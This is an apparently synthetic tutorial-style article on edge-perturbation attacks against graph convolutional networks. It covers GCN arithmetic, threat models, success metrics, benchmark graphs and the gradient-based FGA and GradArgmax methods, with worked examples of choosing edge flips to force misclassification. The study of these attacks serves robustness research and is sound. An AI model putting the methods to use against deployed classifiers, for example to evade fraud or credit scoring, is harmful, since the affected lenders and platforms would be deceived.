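# Edge-Perturbation Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks: Gradient-Guided and Iterative Methods Compared

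## What does a graph convolutional network compute, and what can an attacker change?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) assigns a class to each node of a graph using the node's own features and those of the nodes around it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the version that most later work uses. Because the calculation uses the links between nodes, someone who can add or remove links can change the predicted classes. An edge-perturbation attack tries to do this with as few changes as possible. The first such attacks appeared within months of each other in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) and *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018). Dai and colleagues had credit scoring in mind. If a lender's model rates customers partly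 by whom they know, a fraudster can improve his rating by connecting to people with good credit.

### The task and the network

The usual test case is a citation network, in which each node is a paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and each class is a research topic. Cora, a graph used throughout the attack literature, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics in the version that Kipf and Welling used (other versions differ somewhat). Each paper has a list of 1,433 ones and zeros that record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in it. Training uses the topics of only 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and the network has to predict the topics of the rest, a task called node classification. In the standard setup, called transductive, training uses the features and links of every paper, including those the network will later classify, but not the topics of those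 papers.

Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row of word indicators per node. From these the two-layer GCN computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The weight matrix W₀, learned in training, condenses each paper's 1,433 indicators into a shorter list of numbers. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A second learned matrix, W₁, turns each list into one score per class. Multiplying by Â again mixes each node's scores with its neighbours' scores, and softmax converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. For each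 node, the network predicts the class with the highest probability in that node's row of Z.

The matrix Â is A after two adjustments. Putting a 1 in every diagonal position gives each node a link to itself, a self-loop, without which a node's own features would drop out of its sum. Degree normalisation then scales each entry by the number of links at both ends:

Â_ij = 1 / √(d_i · d_j) if i and j share an edge or i = j, and 0 otherwise

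Here d_i is the number of neighbours of node i, plus one for the self-loop. The scaling keeps the sums for nodes with many neighbours from becoming too large.

The edges contribute much of a GCN's accuracy. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for an ordinary two-layer network without access to the edges. Much of the GCN's advantage comes from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines the edge homophily ratio as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The edge counts in *Open-World Lifelong Graph Learning* (2023) give ratios of about 81% for Cora, 74% for CiteSeer and 80% for PubMed, all of which are citation networks. Averaging over a paper's neighbours therefore mostly means averaging over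 papers on the same topic, which reduces the effect of chance variation in any one paper's vocabulary.

Because of this dependence, an attacker can change a node's prediction without altering that node's own features or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*.

### What one edge changes

If a paper t has three neighbours, each of which also has three neighbours, every d is 4 and t's sum has four terms (its own and its neighbours'), each with weight 0.25. Suppose an attacker links t to a paper v that previously had one neighbour, raising d_t from 4 to 5 and d_v from 2 to 3. The weight of t's own features falls to 0.20, the weight of each old neighbour falls to 0.224, and v enters with a weight of 1/√15, or about 0.258, the largest in the sum. In the second layer v enters again, with a list that already includes features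 from its original neighbour. Removing an edge deletes one term and increases the weights of the others.

If t had 99 neighbours instead of three and the rest of the example stayed the same, the new paper v would supply about 1% of the total weight in t's sum instead of 23%. This probably explains much of why nodes with more neighbours are harder to attack, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger tests, in which attacks on high-degree nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even though the models had no defence.

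Two layers also limit how far an edge's influence travels. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, put this as a property of the matrix: the entry of Âᵏ for two nodes is non-zero exactly when the shortest path between them has at most k steps. With two layers, t's prediction depends on t, its neighbours and their neighbours. If the network's weights stay fixed, the effect of a flip then depends on where it falls:

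- A flip at t changes t's sum directly, as in the example.
- A flip at one of t's neighbours changes the list which that neighbour contributes to t.
- A flip that joins a paper two steps away to some remote paper brings no new features within reach. It still has a small effect, since it raises the degree of the two-step paper and so lowers its weight.
- A flip farther out has no effect on t at all.

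*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025), which evolves sets of flips by trial and selection, treats flips of the last type as wasted budget and excludes them from its search.

### The linearised model

Many attackers do their planning on a simpler model than the GCN. If one leaves out the ReLU, the two multiplications by Â come together and the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W:

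scores = Â² X W

*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) treats this linear model as a classifier in its own right. It is logistic regression on features already smoothed by Â², and its predictions depend on nodes up to two hops away, as in a two-layer GCN. Zügner and colleagues had already used the same linear form as a surrogate model in Nettack, their 2018 attack. The attacker trains the surrogate and attacks it, in the hope that the resulting flips will also fool the real model.

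The linear form makes the attacker's job much more transparent. Softmax drops out, because the attacker is interested in the gap between two classes' log-probabilities and softmax shifts both by the same amount. An attack on edges also leaves the features alone, so the product XW is a fixed table C with a row for each node and a column for each class. The score of class c for the target node t is then

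score(t, c) = Σ_v [Â²]_tv · C_vc

Every node v within two steps of t has a fixed score for each class, C_vc, and the edges determine only the weight each score receives. The attacker therefore only has to change t's row of Â² to give more weight to nodes with high scores for a wrong class. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates any entry of this row in constant time after an edge flip, which lets Nettack compute t's new class scores exactly instead of estimating them.

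Later attacks have continued to use the surrogate. Zügner and Günnemann adopted it in 2019 (keeping the softmax), Li and colleagues built their large-graph attack on it in 2020, and *PEANUT* (2026), which needs neither gradients nor the victim's parameters, derives its node-level perturbation from a two-layer linear model. The victim model, the one under attack, has a ReLU and its own weights, so the best flip on the surrogate may not be the best flip on the victim. Only experiments can determine how well flips transfer.

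### The attacker's problem

With A′ as the changed adjacency matrix and y as the target's true class, a targeted attack on node t tries to solve

maximise over A′: max_{c ≠ y} score(t, c) − score(t, y), with at most Δ edge flips

The quantity here is the negative of the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The model mislabels t once the margin drops below zero. Δ is the budget, and each flip counts once against it, even though it changes two entries of the symmetric matrix A.

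A targeted attack tries to make the model misclassify one chosen node. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes, so it must spread its budget among them. For targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues distinguished the target from the attacker nodes, whose edges the attacker can alter. In a direct attack, the attacker flips the target's own edges. In an influence attack, the attacker flips edges elsewhere in the graph, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change how a model classifies an account he doesn't control. The arithmetic above suggests that influence attacks should be weaker, because their effect must pass through a neighbour's sum before it reaches the target.

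Even a small change can be conspicuous, so several authors add constraints beyond the budget. Zügner and colleagues accept a flip only if a statistical test detects no difference between the old and new distributions of node degrees. The test is so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail it 95% of the time. Zügner and Günnemann also forbid flips that leave a node with no edges. Dai and colleagues confine the changes to a neighbourhood of the target, arguing that a sudden friendship between people with no friends in common looks suspicious.

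According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), real adversaries may not have the freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that many attacks assume, so the importance of robustness varies with the setting. Citation graphs are a fairly artificial case, because an author can add a reference to a preprint but nobody can easily delete one from somebody else's published paper. Fake friendships on a social network, by contrast, are easy to create.

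The effect of an attack also depends on whether the attacker changes the graph before or after training. In an evasion attack, the model has already been trained on the clean graph, and the attacker changes only the graph used for prediction. In a poisoning attack, the model trains on the changed graph, so the attacker has to choose flips that will still do harm after the model has fitted its weights to them. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the model's training problem. The two-step limit no longer applies, because a flip near a labelled paper can shift the learned weights and with them any prediction in the graph.

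Researchers disagree about which setting to study. Zügner and colleagues regarded evasion as unrealistic for transductive learning, where the model trains on the same graph it has to classify, so they retrained the victim after the attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues study evasion without the transductive setup. They train on one part of the graph and attack predictions on nodes excluded from training, because a model trained on the whole clean graph could in principle be perfectly robust just by memorising it. Both groups worry that testing a fixed model on its own training graph shows little about its real robustness.

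The last difference is what the attacker knows. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, distinguish three levels:

- A white-box attacker has everything: parameters, features, graph and training labels.
- A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model's parameters, and trains a surrogate to make up for them.
- A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels. He can see the graph and the features, and can query the model for its outputs.

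Dai and colleagues divide the black-box level further, by whether a query returns confidence scores or only a label and by whether the attacker can query the nodes he wants to attack. Papers don't always use these labels the same way, so attacks reported under the same label may assume different access. Li and colleagues, for example, describe training a surrogate as a way to carry out a black-box attack, which would be grey-box under Jin and colleagues' definitions. Ngo and colleagues chose the grey-box setting for their benchmark as a compromise between realism and the ability to diagnose weaknesses. A grey-box attacker can still use gradients because he has full access to the surrogate, though not to the victim model.

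### Why the attacker has to search

An attacker looking for the best set of flips quickly has too many combinations to try as the set grows. A graph with N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the attacker can flip any pair by removing its edge or adding one if there is none. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, write an attack as a vector with one yes-or-no entry per pair, which comes to 3,665,278 entries for Cora's 2,708 nodes. Testing each flip on its own is feasible on a model this small, but there are about 6.7 trillion sets of two flips and about 5.5 × 10³⁰ sets of five. A direct attack has only 2,707 candidate flips, but these still allow some 10¹⁵ sets of five. A global attack that may change 5% of Cora's edges can make 271 flips, and the number of possible sets has more than 1,200 digits.

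Machine learning usually handles a large search by following a gradient in small steps, but an edge is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount. Attackers can still treat the entries of A as continuous, calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each, and use the results to choose which entries to flip. On large graphs, storing the gradient becomes an obstacle. A is almost entirely zeros and takes little memory, but the gradient has a value for every pair of nodes, linked or not. For the 169,343 papers of OGB-arXiv, the largest graph in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, that is nearly 29 billion values.

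Every practical attack therefore searches this space approximately, and two choices account for most of the differences between attacks. The first is how to score a flip. Nettack computes the surrogate's new margin exactly. Dai and colleagues' white-box method uses the gradient of the loss, which is quick to compute but describes only an infinitesimal change. Wu and colleagues average gradients along a path from one state of the edge to the other. EvA uses no gradients and measures the victim model's accuracy directly. What the score measures also matters. *PEANUT* picks the perturbation that moves the nodes' internal representations farthest, but no prediction changes if the ranking of the classes stays the same.

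The attacker also chooses how often to recompute the scores. Wu and colleagues' procedure scores all edges once, then flips them in order of score until the budget runs out. Nettack and the attack of Li and colleagues make one flip, rescore the remaining candidates on the changed graph, and repeat. Xu and colleagues' projected gradient descent treats every possible flip as a fraction between 0 and 1, adjusts all the fractions together over many steps, and converts them into whole flips at the end.

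Rescoring takes time, and how much it can help depends on how strongly flips interact. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found many pairs of edges whose joint effect on the loss differs from their separate effects, sometimes even in direction. A list sorted once cannot account for these interactions. An attack that rescores after every flip accounts for the flips it has already made, but it still cannot find two flips that work only as a pair.

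## How is the success of an attack measured?

Papers on targeted attacks mostly use four measures of success, and papers on global attacks use accuracy. Two attacks can rank differently depending on the measure, and results on every measure depend on the graph, target nodes and budget the researcher chose.

### Measures for targeted attacks

The attack success rate is the share of target nodes that the model misclassifies within a given budget of edge flips, so it means little without that budget. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) plots the rate for every budget from 1 to 20 flips, but its main table gives only the rate at 20. That rate counts a node misclassified after one flip the same as a node that needed all 20, and a narrow misclassification the same as one made with near certainty.

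Some papers report the complement of the misclassification rate, the share of targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. This makes tables easy to misread. The pseudocode of Ngo and colleagues adds one to the "success rate" when the model still classifies a node correctly, although their tables report misclassification.

Both figures need to be compared with the result on the unchanged graph. Zügner and colleagues attacked only nodes that their surrogate model classified correctly, yet a GCN trained on the unchanged graph got just 90% of their Cora targets right. An attack that left 60% correct would have lowered that model's accuracy on the targets by 30 percentage points, not 40.

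The classification margin measures how close a node is to changing class. Zügner and colleagues computed it from the softmax probabilities, so it runs from 1 (certain and right) to −1 (certain and wrong). Other researchers use the raw scores before softmax, which have no fixed range, so the two kinds of margin can't be compared directly. An average margin can also be misleading, because an attack can lower it by pushing already misclassified nodes further into the wrong class. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) notes that, for the same reason, a global attack that uses the average margin as its objective can waste budget on nodes the model already gets wrong.

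Chen and colleagues also report the average number of modified links, which is the number of flips an attack needs to fool the model on a target, averaged over all targets. They stop after 20 flips and count every failure as 20. Attacks that need fewer flips score better, but the average combines actual counts for the successes with an arbitrary count for the failures, since an attack that fails after 20 flips might have succeeded after 21 or 200.

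The success rate and the average number of flips also constrain each other. Each failure counts as 20 flips, so with a success rate s, the failures alone contribute 20 × (1 − s) to the average. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 6.31% for random flips against a GCN on Cora, so the average should be at least 18.74, but they give 16.99. Perhaps they counted flips up to the first misclassification for the average but measured success after all 20 flips, by which point a later random flip could have restored the correct prediction.

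### Two attacks that swap places

Suppose two attacks target the same five nodes. Attack A fools the model on three of them after 2 flips each and fails on the other two. Attack B fools it on four nodes, after 8, 8, 9 and 11 flips, and fails on the fifth. After 20 flips, A's margins are −0.9 on three nodes and 0.3 on two, while B's are −0.1 on four nodes and 0.2 on one.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Stronger |
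|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, up to 5 flips | 60% | 0% | A |
| Success rate, up to 20 flips | 60% | 80% | B |
| Share still correct after 20 flips | 40% | 20% | B |
| Average modified links, cap of 20 | 9.2 | 11.2 | A |
| Average modified links, cap of 40 | 17.2 | 15.2 | B |
| Average margin after 20 flips | −0.42 | −0.04 | A |

The attacks are the same in each row. Raising the cap from 20 to 40 reverses the ranking by modified links only because each failure is counted at the cap, and A has two failures while B has one.

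Success rate and the average number of modified links also gave different rankings in Chen and colleagues' experiments on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. Nettack fooled a GCN on 83% of the targets, and DICE fooled it on 50%. DICE removes some of the target's edges at random and adds random edges to nodes of other classes. But DICE modified slightly fewer links on average, 11.85 against Nettack's 11.89.

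Plotting the success rate at each budget avoids most of the problems with choosing a single budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot the share of targets still classified correctly, using the strongest attack they found at each budget, and summarise the curve by the area under it. The area doesn't depend on one chosen budget either, but it averages over small and large budgets.

### Accuracy under a global budget

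For global attacks, researchers report accuracy over the test nodes after the attacker has changed a given share of the edges. Jin and colleagues tested shares from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and Mujkanovic and colleagues tested up to 15%. Accuracy doesn't show which nodes changed class, and a node that the attack happens to correct offsets one that it causes to be misclassified.

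The same percentage of edges also allows different amounts of change on different graphs. Five per cent is about 836 flips on PolBlogs, which has 1,222 nodes in the version that Zügner and colleagues used, but only 263 on Cora, which has 2,708. PolBlogs therefore gets seven times as many flips per node. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) add in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that the attacker can place these flips anywhere, so a modest global percentage allows very heavy changes around individual nodes.

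After enough edge changes, the graph is so damaged that the defender would do better to ignore it. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop measuring at this point. To find it, they train an ordinary neural network on the features alone and find the budget at which the attacked model's accuracy falls to the same level. They measure the area between the two accuracy curves up to that budget, on a scale where 0% is the features-only network's performance and 100% is perfect accuracy.

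Global accuracy and targeted success rates are not comparable, because researchers running a targeted experiment usually restore the clean graph after each target and give every node a fresh budget. A success rate of 100% therefore doesn't mean that one changed graph fools the model on every node. In Cora, budgets of degree plus two for every node would add up to nearly 16,000 flips, about three times the number of edges in the graph.

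### The graphs and their versions

Most experiments use a few small graphs: the citation networks Cora, Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, and PolBlogs, a network of links between blogs in two classes of political leaning. PolBlogs has no node features, so a GCN can use only the links. It is also much denser than the others. The mean degree in the table is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

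| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Cora-ML, largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | Zügner and colleagues |
| CiteSeer | 3,312 | 4,732 | 2.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| CiteSeer, largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | Zügner and colleagues |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 4.5 | Ngo and colleagues |
| PolBlogs | 1,490 | 19,090 | 25.6 | Chen and colleagues |
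| PolBlogs, largest component | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | Zügner and colleagues |

Zügner and colleagues keep only the graph's largest connected component, the biggest piece in which a path joins every pair of nodes.

Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs, and Jin and colleagues list them separately, but the names are not always used reliably. Zügner and colleagues describe their data as Cora-ML but label the results column "Cora". Edge counts also vary for Cora itself. Chen and colleagues count 5,429 edges, Gosch and colleagues 5,278, and Jin and colleagues 5,069. Ngo and colleagues pair 5,069 edges with 2,708 nodes, which probably mixes the edge count of the largest component with the node count of the whole graph. A 5% budget allows 271, 263 or 253 flips, depending on the count used. These differences are small, but Cora and Cora-ML differ enough that a success rate on one does not replicate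 a success rate on the other.

### Labels and target nodes

Zügner and colleagues split the nodes into 20% labelled and 80% unlabelled. They train on half of the labelled nodes and use the other half for validation, to decide when to stop training. Other papers describe the same split as 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test. On Cora this gives about 270 training labels, nearly twice the 140 that Kipf and Welling used, so the clean accuracies in attack papers may differ from theirs.

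Researchers usually attack only test nodes that the model classifies correctly, since there is nothing to gain from attacking the others. Which of the correct nodes they pick matters a good deal. The rule that Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018 takes 40 per split:

- the 10 nodes with the highest classification margin
- the 10 with the lowest margin
- 20 more at random

Many later papers copied this mixture of targets. It guarantees some easy and some hard targets, but it isn't a representative sample of the graph, so an average over it doesn't estimate how vulnerable a typical node is. Each split has only 40 targets, so one node changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, which is a reason to repeat the experiment on several splits (Zügner and colleagues used five).

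The rule also ignores degree. Ngo and colleagues argue that it underrepresents well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack. Their benchmark uses 50 targets: 10 each with the highest degree, lowest degree, highest margin and lowest margin, plus 10 chosen at random. Mujkanovic and colleagues draw 20 nodes from each of six degree groups, ranging from one neighbour to 15 to 25 neighbours. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses 1,000 random test nodes per graph, which gives a better estimate for the typical node but less information about the rare well-connected ones.

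### How many flips are too many?

Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the target's degree plus two, so that well-connected nodes get more flips. *Quantifying the Noise* uses the degree alone. Ngo and colleagues try every budget from 1 to 5 whatever the degree, and Chen and colleagues allow up to 20. These rules allow at most 6, 4, 5 and 20 flips, respectively, for a paper with four neighbours, and 29, 27, 5 and 20 for a blog with 27.

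Twenty flips is a lot on Cora, where the mean degree is about 4. The attacker can remove all four of a typical node's edges and add 16 new ones. The weight of the node's own features in its first-layer sum then drops from 1/5 to 1/17, and the rest of the sum comes from neighbours the attacker chose. With this many flips, strong attacks succeed so often that success rate alone barely separates them. Two variants of Chen and colleagues' attack both reached 100% against a GCN on Cora, and their results differed only in the average number of modified links (2.54 against 3.21). Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their attacks broke virtually all targets within a budget of twice the degree, or eight flips for a node with four neighbours.

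Weak attacks need more edges to succeed. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML by linking each target to nodes of another class with very similar features, the median node with a single neighbour withstood more than ten added edges. A cap of 20 can therefore distinguish a poor attack from a good one, but it does little to rank the good ones.

Gosch and colleagues raise a deeper objection to large budgets: the changed graph may really indicate a different class for the target node. Nobody can check this directly on a citation network, so they generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with edge probabilities fitted to Cora. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute each node's most probable class exactly. They then linked each target to nodes of the other class and recomputed its most probable class.

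The attack success rate counts a changed prediction as a model failure even when the attack has changed the node's most probable class, which makes the new prediction the best use of the evidence. In one setting, the best possible classifier gets 68% of nodes right from features alone and 92% from features and edges together. A single added edge changed the most probable class of 9% of the targets in that setting, and a budget of the target's degree plus two changed it for 99%. Where features alone allowed 93% accuracy, the larger budget still changed it for 52%.

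This objection has limits. The graphs are synthetic, and forging a paper's citations does not change its topic, just as a fraudster with 20 fake friends is still a fraudster. But a large budget mostly tests whether the model relies on edges at all, which any model that uses them must do to some extent. Small budgets are better at revealing a weakness in how a GCN uses edges.

### Retraining and random baselines

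Ngo and colleagues test each set of edge flips twice, as evasion on the original model and as poisoning after retraining it. Retraining adds randomness because the model starts from new random weights each time, so Zügner and colleagues averaged over 10 retrained models. Against one defence, Mujkanovic and colleagues at first found flips that worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. The victim model's settings, such as its number of layers, also affect the result.

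A random baseline shows how much of the damage comes from the budget and how much from the choice of edges. On Zügner and colleagues' Cora targets, adding random edges to nodes of other classes reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 90% to 61%, so an attack with the same budget should get credit only for any drop below 61%.

Random baselines differ widely between papers. Zügner and colleagues' baseline uses the true classes and always changes the target's own edges. Chen and colleagues' random attack flips node pairs anywhere in the graph, and with 20 flips it never fooled a GCN on PolBlogs. An attack therefore looks much better when compared with Chen and colleagues' baseline than with Zügner and colleagues'. Ngo and colleagues' baseline uses no gradient or surrogate model, but it is only partly random because it chooses which nodes to connect by their degree and features.

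Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on how strong a baseline it is compared with. On PolBlogs, the gradient attack that Zügner and colleagues tested in 2018 reduced the share of target nodes classified correctly from 93% on the clean graph to 41%, but their random baseline reduced it further, to 36%.

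## How does a gradient choose the edge to flip?

Gradient saliency ranks the possible edge flips by the derivative of a loss with respect to the entries of the adjacency matrix A. The attacker then makes the highest-ranked flip that the graph allows. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) of Chen and colleagues, the GradArgmax attack of Dai and colleagues and the Simplified Gradient Attack (SGA) of Li and colleagues all work this way. They differ in the loss they differentiate, the node pairs they consider and how often they recompute the derivatives.

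### Differentiating the loss by the edges

To train a GCN, software calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on A, so the same software can calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry of A. An attacker keeps the trained weights fixed and looks for changes to A that raise the loss.

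The training loss covers all labelled nodes, so Chen and colleagues define a separate loss for the target node t:

L_t = −ln(p_y)

Here p_y is the probability that the GCN gives to t's true class. The loss is zero if the model is certain and right, and it grows as p_y falls. The gradient is a matrix of the same size as A, with entries

g_ij = ∂L_t / ∂A_ij

Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the link between i and j became slightly stronger. The attacker has to extrapolate from this tiny change to a whole flip. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, write the extrapolation as

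change in L_t ≈ g_ij × change in A_ij

where the change in A_ij is +1 for adding an edge and −1 for removing one. They study attacks that distort a model's confidence and leave its predicted classes alone. They started from FGA, which they call widely used, and they apply the same estimate to the gap between the two most probable classes to predict which flips would change the class.

The software treats the two entries of an edge, A_ij and A_ji, as separate variables, and their derivatives, g_ij and g_ji, usually differ. FGA replaces both derivatives with their average, (g_ij + g_ji) / 2, and sets the diagonal to zero so that the attack never selects a self-loop. For every pair, the average is half the combined effect of the two entries, so both rank the pairs in the same order.

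### Which flips the sign allows

The sign of the derivative shows whether a stronger or a weaker link would raise the loss. Since an entry of A can only be 0 or 1, half of the possible cases are of no use to the attacker:

| Derivative of the loss | Edge absent | Edge present |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Add the edge | Discard |
| Negative | Discard | Remove the edge |

A positive derivative on an existing edge means that the attacker would gain by strengthening it, for example because it links t to a paper on another topic, but its entry is already 1 and can't be raised. A negative derivative on an absent edge means that the attacker would gain by lowering an entry that is already 0. Either kind of pair can have the largest absolute derivative in the matrix, so an attack that doesn't check the derivative's sign against the current entry could choose a change that can't be made.

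Chen and colleagues describe the check in terms of the original graph, and their pseudocode leaves it out. In an attack with several flips, the check has to use the current graph, or the attack could add the same edge twice and turn its adjacency matrix entry into a 2.

Li and colleagues combine the ranking and the sign rule in one number, the structure score:

S_ij = g_ij × (1 − 2A_ij)

The bracket is +1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one, so every useful flip has a positive score and every impossible flip has a negative score. The attacker picks the pair with the largest score.

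The signs reverse if the attacker differentiates the classification margin, because he wants to lower it. *ATEX-CF* (2026), which relates attack edges to the edges that explain a prediction, gives this version of the rule, in which the attacker adds the edge with the most negative derivative or removes the one with the most positive.

### A worked example

A one-layer linear GCN with two classes is simple enough to differentiate by hand. Each node's features reduce to one feature score, which is the node's score for the target's true class minus its score for the other class. The target's margin is the weighted sum of its own feature score and its neighbours' feature scores.

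Suppose the target t has two neighbours. All three nodes have a feature score of +1 and degree 3, counting the self-loop. Each of the three weights is 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3, so the margin is 1 and the model classifies t correctly.

The attacker is considering two new neighbours. Node p has degree 2 and a feature score of −2.8. Node q has a score of −5.2, which is much stronger evidence for the wrong class, but its degree of 8 reduces its weight. Let a be the weight of the new edge, which goes from 0 to 1, and let s and d be the new neighbour's score and degree. Then

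margin(a) = 1/(3 + a) + 2/√(3(3 + a)) + a·s/√((3 + a)(d + a))

The terms belong to t itself, its two old neighbours and the new neighbour, in that order. At a = 0 the derivative is

s/√(3d) − 2/9

The fraction s/√(3d) is the new neighbour's score times the weight it would have at the current degrees. The 2/9 is the same for every new neighbour and comes from dilution, the loss of weight in the existing terms as t's degree rises. The derivative is −1.365 for p and −1.284 for q, so p ranks first by gradient.

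The table adds three other pairs to show how the rule treats them. Nodes r and h are further papers of t's own class.

| Pair | Edge now | Degree of the other node | Its feature score | Derivative of the margin | Useful flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t and p | absent | 2 | −2.8 | −1.365 | add |
| t and q | absent | 8 | −5.2 | −1.284 | add |
| t and r | absent | 3 | +1 | +0.111 | none |
| t and h | absent | 27 | +1 | −0.111 | add |
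| t and an old neighbour | present | 3 | +1 | +0.056 | remove |

Linking t to r would strengthen the correct prediction, so the attacker discards that pair. Node h has the same feature score as r, but its degree is 27, so linking to it would add less to the sum than dilution removes. A new link can therefore lower the margin even if it leads to a paper on the target's own topic.

The last row shows why the attacker has to combine the two entries of an edge. Strengthening the entry in t's row would raise the margin at a rate of 0.111, while strengthening the mirror entry would lower it at a rate of 0.056, because the mirror entry only raises the neighbour's degree. Each derivative in the table is the sum of the derivatives for both entries. FGA averages them instead, so its values would be half as large.

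If we extrapolate the derivatives to a whole flip, adding p would change the margin from 1 to −0.365 and adding q would change it to −0.284, so both estimates predict a misclassification. But p is the wrong choice, because the derivative at a = 0 ignores the increase in p's own degree that the new edge would cause. More generally, Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe how a flip can even move the loss in the opposite direction from the one its derivative indicates.

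### The Fast Gradient Attack

Chen and colleagues apply the rule one flip at a time:

1. Train a GCN on the original graph.
2. Compute the target's loss and its derivative with respect to every entry of A.
3. Average the two derivatives of each pair and set the diagonal to zero.
4. Discard the impossible flips and choose the remaining pair with the largest absolute derivative.
5. Add the edge if the derivative is positive, or remove it if the derivative is negative.
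6. Go back to step 2 with the changed graph, until the budget is used up.

Steps 2 to 6 never return to step 1, so each new gradient reflects the flips made so far but still uses the weights the GCN learned from the clean graph. Chen and colleagues then retrain the GCN on the changed graph to test the attack, so the flips also have to work against weights that were not used to choose them.

Step 4 can be a direct attack, an influence attack (which the paper calls indirect) or an "unlimited" attack, which considers all pairs of nodes. The paper also suggests a defensive use, in which someone who doesn't want a classifier to identify him changes a few of his own links. This would be a direct attack, since most people control only their own links.

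### GradArgmax

Dai and colleagues derived nearly the same rule in the same year, for a broader family of graph neural networks in which each node repeatedly combines messages from its neighbours. In such a network two unlinked nodes exchange no message, so there is nothing to differentiate for an absent edge. Dai and colleagues therefore give every pair of nodes a coefficient that multiplies the message between them. The coefficient is 1 for linked nodes and 0 for the rest, so the network's output stays the same, but the loss now has a derivative for every pair. As they point out, these coefficients are the adjacency matrix. Their GradArgmax attack picks the pairs with the largest absolute derivatives, adding an edge where the derivative is positive and removing one where it is negative.

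GradArgmax changes the graph one edge at a time, but its paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker recomputes the gradient after each flip. Li and colleagues read it as computing the gradient once for the whole budget. If so, GradArgmax ranks the possible flips once, while FGA ranks them again after each flip. This difference disappears when the budget is one flip.

Dai and colleagues' node classification experiment directly checks how well the gradient ranks flips. The attacker could remove only one edge, which had to be within two steps of the target. There are few such edges, so Dai and colleagues also tried every one and recorded the best possible result. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes. Finance is a graph of 2.4 million nodes built from one day's transactions at an online business.

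| Graph | No attack | GradArgmax | Best possible removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 71.6% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 86.3% | 85.2% |

The gradient achieved 93% to 95% of the possible accuracy loss on the three citation graphs and about two thirds on Finance. This is good evidence for the method, but only on the easier task of removing edges. A removal has few candidates, while an addition has thousands, many with similar derivatives, like p and q.

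The gradient was less useful when Dai and colleagues attacked a network that classifies whole graphs. They suspect that the network's last step, which sums the representations of all the nodes, spreads the gradient so evenly that most pairs of nodes get similar gradients.

### What a dense gradient costs

At the usual four bytes per entry, a gradient matrix of the same size as A takes up the following space:

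| Graph | Nodes | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7.3 million | 29 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 389 million | 1.6 GB |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 28.7 billion | 115 GB |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 54.3 billion | 217 GB |

When Ngo and colleagues ran FGA on OGB-arXiv, it needed more than 100 GiB and ran out of memory on their 44 GB graphics cards. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix would still take 57 GB.

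A complete attack can need far more memory than the gradient matrix alone. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) put the memory for a dense attack on PubMed at around 20 GB, nearly 13 times the size of the gradient. The difference is probably because the calculation keeps several dense matrices at once.

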